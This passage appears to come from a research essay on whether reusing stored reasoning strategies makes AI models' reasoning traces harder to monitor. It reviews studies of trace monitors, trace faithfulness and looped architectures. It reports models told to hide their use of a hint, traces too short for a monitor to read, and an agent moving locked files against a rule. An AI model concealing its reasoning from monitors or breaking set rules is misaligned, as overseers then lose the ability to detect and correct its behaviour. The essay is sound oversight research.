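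A weak flag can still be useful. In the original example, a flagged trace is 20 times as likely to be bad as a random one, so a more resource-intensive check could start with the flagged traces. Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less when the operator can easily ask the model for another attempt. A baseline should work best in software that sends nearly identical requests, because honest traces in that setting might depart from it very rarely.

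### Reviewing a strategy once

A store also allows people to inspect a strategy before a system uses it thousands of times. This argument has three premises:

1. The stored strategy determines what the system does each time it reuses it.
2. A reviewer can tell whether the strategy is sound.
3. A strategy that passed review remains sound in later uses.

The argument that predictable reasoning is easier to monitor is most convincing for stored programs, because people can read them and they run the same way each time. It is weaker for written advice, which the model can apply in different ways, and it hardly holds for strategies trained into a model's weights.

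*GitOfThoughts* (2026) makes an agent's reasoning easier to review by storing it in git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each scored thought becomes an entry in the history, so people can compare versions or merge the memories of two agents. But stored reasoning improved accuracy only when the new problem was nearly identical to an old one, with a cosine similarity above about 0.8. Even a model 4.5 times larger couldn't extract a reusable method from a worked example. If stored reasoning helps only with near-copies, a person who reviews one entry is checking reasoning that applies to few new problems.

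Even a sound program can do harm, because the review doesn't cover how the system uses it. A routine for paying invoices will pay a thief if the system gives it the thief's account number. The system might also run the routine on a price quotation instead of an invoice. Combining routines creates further risks. One routine that looks up customer records and another that emails a file may each be harmless, but running them in sequence could leak the records. A hundred reviewed routines can form 9,900 ordered pairs and 970,200 ordered triples, far too many for people to review.

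Reviewers also miss errors in the strategies themselves. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a jury of three OpenAI models on analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jurors saw the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a reference answer, then voted to label each analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On 59 analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the jury matched the human label 42 percent of the time, while labelling every analysis correct would have matched 53 percent of the time. Across analyses by three models, the jury labelled only four of the 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

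In one case, the jury unanimously accepted a false claim that null characters within a text would make a C program reserve too little memory to copy it. Many real security flaws look like this, but C uses a null character to mark the end of a text, and the functions that measure and copy the text all stop at the same one, so the program reserves enough memory. A second human expert who received the same material as the jury agreed moderately with the original human labels (a kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The jury's kappa was only about 0.15, so people may be better reviewers than these models.

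A mistake in a stored strategy that gets through review affects every later use. If a model reasons afresh on each of 10,000 requests, with a 1 percent chance of error each time, about 100 answers will be wrong. If all 10,000 requests instead rely on one stored strategy that has a 1 percent chance of being faulty, the expected number is still 100, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

This concentration also has advantages. A fault that affects every answer is easy to notice, and one correction fixes all later uses. Even if a fault affects only 2 percent of uses, a random sample of 100 has an 87 percent chance of including at least one failure. Reviewing a strategy once is useful, but the operator also has to keep checking samples of its results.

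### Reasoning that no longer needs writing

If hard tasks force a model to reason in writing, reusing a strategy could reduce monitorability by making the tasks easier:

1. A model has to write only the reasoning that it can't do in a single pass.
2. A familiar method leaves less to work out.
3. The model therefore writes less of its reasoning.
4. A monitor needs the missing text to detect misbehaviour.

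A model may write several paragraphs if it has to work out how to count divisors, but only "3 × 3 = 9" or just the answer if it already has the rule.

OpenAI attributes most of Astra's drop in trace monitorability to shorter traces, which often left out or weakened the evidence the monitor needed. Some traces were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap between Astra and Sol largely closed on three tests but remained on two others. In one of those two, which used health questions, a patient's opinion influenced Astra's answers, but the reasons in the traces seemed unrelated to that opinion.

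Astra can also solve much harder math problems than GPT-5.6 Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured the difficulty at which a model solves competition math problems half the time without a written trace, expressing difficulty as a length of time. The result was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems during training, so part of the difference could come from remembered solutions. Astra may also know more methods or do more calculation in each pass, and the measurement can't separate these explanations.

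A change in architecture can increase how much a model computes in each pass. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, reported that part of Astra uses "recurrent depth", or looping, in which the model runs the same layers several times before it writes a token. In the earlier example, looping all 48 layers four times would give each pass 192 layers of computation, so the model would need to write only two tokens before its answer instead of nine. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that monitoring might become harder, but for reasons that don't depend on such changes. He and other OpenAI researchers said that the company had limited looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible.

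Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, tested the effect of looping directly. They ran Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, a small open model, with four and with eight loops, and gave it the correct answer presented as a user's guess. A monitor then checked whether the trace acknowledged using the guess. When they told the model to hide this, the monitorability score on logic questions fell from 77.9 percent with four loops to 41.8 percent with eight. It also fell on science and engineering questions but stayed fairly stable on the other five tasks. Looped models weren't consistently less monitorable than ordinary models of similar size or depth. More computation per token can reduce monitorability but doesn't always.

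The weakest premise is that a monitor needs the missing text. Reasoning models write many surplus steps, and losing those may do little harm. Yan and colleagues had a model remove redundant reasoning from traces while keeping the answers and the key logical connections. OwlSight's average score fell from 69.6 to 65.5 for detecting a specific behaviour, such as leaking a particular email address, and from 66.8 to 60.8 for detecting a general one, such as any privacy leak. The loss is moderate, but the test may understate the effect of reuse. The traces started out complete, and the model that shortened them was told to keep the key connections, which a model reusing a familiar method may never write.

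Whether a monitor can read a cached strategy also depends on how it is stored. If a system retrieves written advice or a program and logs what it used, a monitor can read the strategy in the log instead of the trace. If the strategy was trained into the model's weights, it may not appear in either.

### Whether the text reflects the computation

A monitor that reads a complete trace can still be misled, because the wording may not show which steps determined the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, took 30 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks and had small Qwen3 models write ten responses to each. At every step of a response, they had the model continue 50 times from that point and counted how often it reached the same final answer. They define the importance of a step as the change in that share:

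importance = P(same answer after the step) − P(same answer before the step)

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and the probability didn't change. When it later wrote a similar sentence about the coordinates of one point, the probability rose from 52 to 94 percent. Sufficiently capable language models beat a simple baseline at identifying the important steps from the text, but fell well short of the best score that the noisy measurements allowed. Training a model specifically for this task helped a lot with responses that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with correct ones.

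Responses to easier problems were less likely to contain any important step. Du and colleagues take this to mean that the written reasoning is largely superfluous on those problems. I don't think this follows, because the 50 continuations also contain reasoning. Suppose a model always factorises 196 and always gets 9. No single step changes the probability of that answer, since every continuation follows the same reasoning, but the model might still fail if it had to answer without writing any reasoning. By this measure, every step of a perfectly predictable strategy has zero importance.

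A step can also help a monitor without affecting the answer. If a model is already almost certain to copy an answer key and then writes that it will, the sentence may not change the probability of copying, but the monitor can use it to detect the copying.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) tested whether correct answers come with correct reasoning. They trained small models (124 million parameters) on artificial word problems for which a program can check every step of the model's reasoning trace. The training problems needed up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems needed 23. The models answered 58 percent of the hardest problems correctly, but 31.6 percent of those correct answers came with an invalid trace.

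More than half of these invalid traces had correct arithmetic and the correct format but failed because a step used the wrong quantities. For example, a trace might add the number of manatees in a marsh where it should add the number of glands in a manatee. If both numbers are 21, the sum is still right. Comparing such a trace with a familiar template wouldn't reveal the error unless the monitor also knew which quantities each step should use. Some of the correct answers may have been luck, since always answering zero would score about 15 percent.

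The researchers also trained models on traces from unrelated problems. None of the traces these models produced was valid, yet they answered 82 percent of problems correctly within the range of difficulty they had trained on. They solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 20 percent of those with 15. This fits the argument from necessity, because the models could apparently solve the short problems without useful text but not the long ones. Large models trained on ordinary language may behave differently. Puduppully and colleagues also stress that an invalid trace doesn't prove that the model did no useful reasoning internally.

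Reasoning text may be hard to monitor even when it reflects the model's computation. In their security study, Li and colleagues found a direction in DeepSeek-14B's internal values associated with identifying a vulnerability. Removing it changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in 5 to 11. This is weak evidence (p = 0.051) that the traces' content about vulnerabilities was connected to the verdicts, yet the jury still couldn't judge the traces reliably.

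In a second study, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority, but a rule that looked only at the final answers did equally well. Success at monitoring therefore doesn't show that traces are faithful. Faithfulness and usefulness to a monitor need separate evidence, including in any claim that caching preserves both.

### Training models to mark their decisions

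Reasoning can become shorter without becoming harder to monitor if the model writes down what the monitor needs. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained two models to put markers in their traces. The model has to state its current best answer at the start and whenever that answer changes, and it puts one marker before the answer each time. Two other markers show whether the model will continue reasoning or stop.

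To make the training data, the researchers cut existing traces off after each step and forced the model to answer. They inserted the new answer into the trace wherever the answer changed, then fine-tuned the model on the resulting traces. Accuracy on AIME 2025 rose from 62.5 to 69.2 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 54.4 to 56.7 percent for GLM-Z1-9B.

A separate monitor can then decide at each new answer whether to let the model continue. On mathematics problems, a monitor that saw only the marked information correctly cut up to 50 percent of the wasted tokens. Tokens counted as wasted if the model wrote them after the right answer had appeared, or in a trace that never reached it.

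The researchers tested safety in Hazardworld, a simulated grid where an agent has to reach objects while avoiding dangerous squares. A program compared each proposed move with rules derived from earlier runs. If the final move was unsafe, the program could replace it with a safe one the agent had proposed earlier in the same trace. This recovered a safe move from 80 percent of the traces that would otherwise have ended with an unsafe one, and success rose from 46 to 96 percent. Language models acting as monitors had trouble recognising the unsafe moves, which suggests that much of the benefit depended on reliable rules.

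The savings and the safety gains come from different tasks, so the study doesn't show both in a single system. The markers show what a model proposes to do but not why. That is enough to keep an agent off a dangerous square, but it may not reveal a bad motive behind a reasonable-looking answer. A reasoning cache could use a similar marker to record which strategy the model is applying and where the model departs from it.

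### The nearest thing to a direct test

A short search found no experiment that measured monitorability with and without a reasoning cache. Such an experiment would give a model the same tasks under both conditions, include known cases of misbehaviour, and compare how many a monitor catches. It would also need to compare traces of equal length, because the cache might affect monitoring only by shortening them.

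The closest study, *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026), examines how agents use reasoning from earlier steps. An agent has to archive unlocked files under a rule against touching locked ones. It sometimes learns that a file's lock has changed, but not whether the file is now locked, which it can always work out from the full history. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2 percent when it reasoned before each action.

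Notes from earlier steps helped an agent that didn't reason, but only while the notes remained true. The researchers took 75 cases in which a note correctly described a file as unlocked, then locked the file. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 10 cases when it had no notes and in 31 when it had them. A person who had reviewed the notes when the agent wrote them would have found nothing wrong.

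When the researchers gave an agent reasoning it had written for a slightly different history, the agent followed that reasoning even where its actual history contradicted it. Filler text of the same length didn't provide the benefit of real reasoning. So in this task, the content of the current reasoning affected the agent's action, as monitoring requires. But text from another situation can also mislead an agent.

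Even with both notes and fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases. In all 21, its trace contained the false conclusion that the file was unlocked, so a monitor that checked the trace against the event history could have caught the mistake before the agent moved the file.
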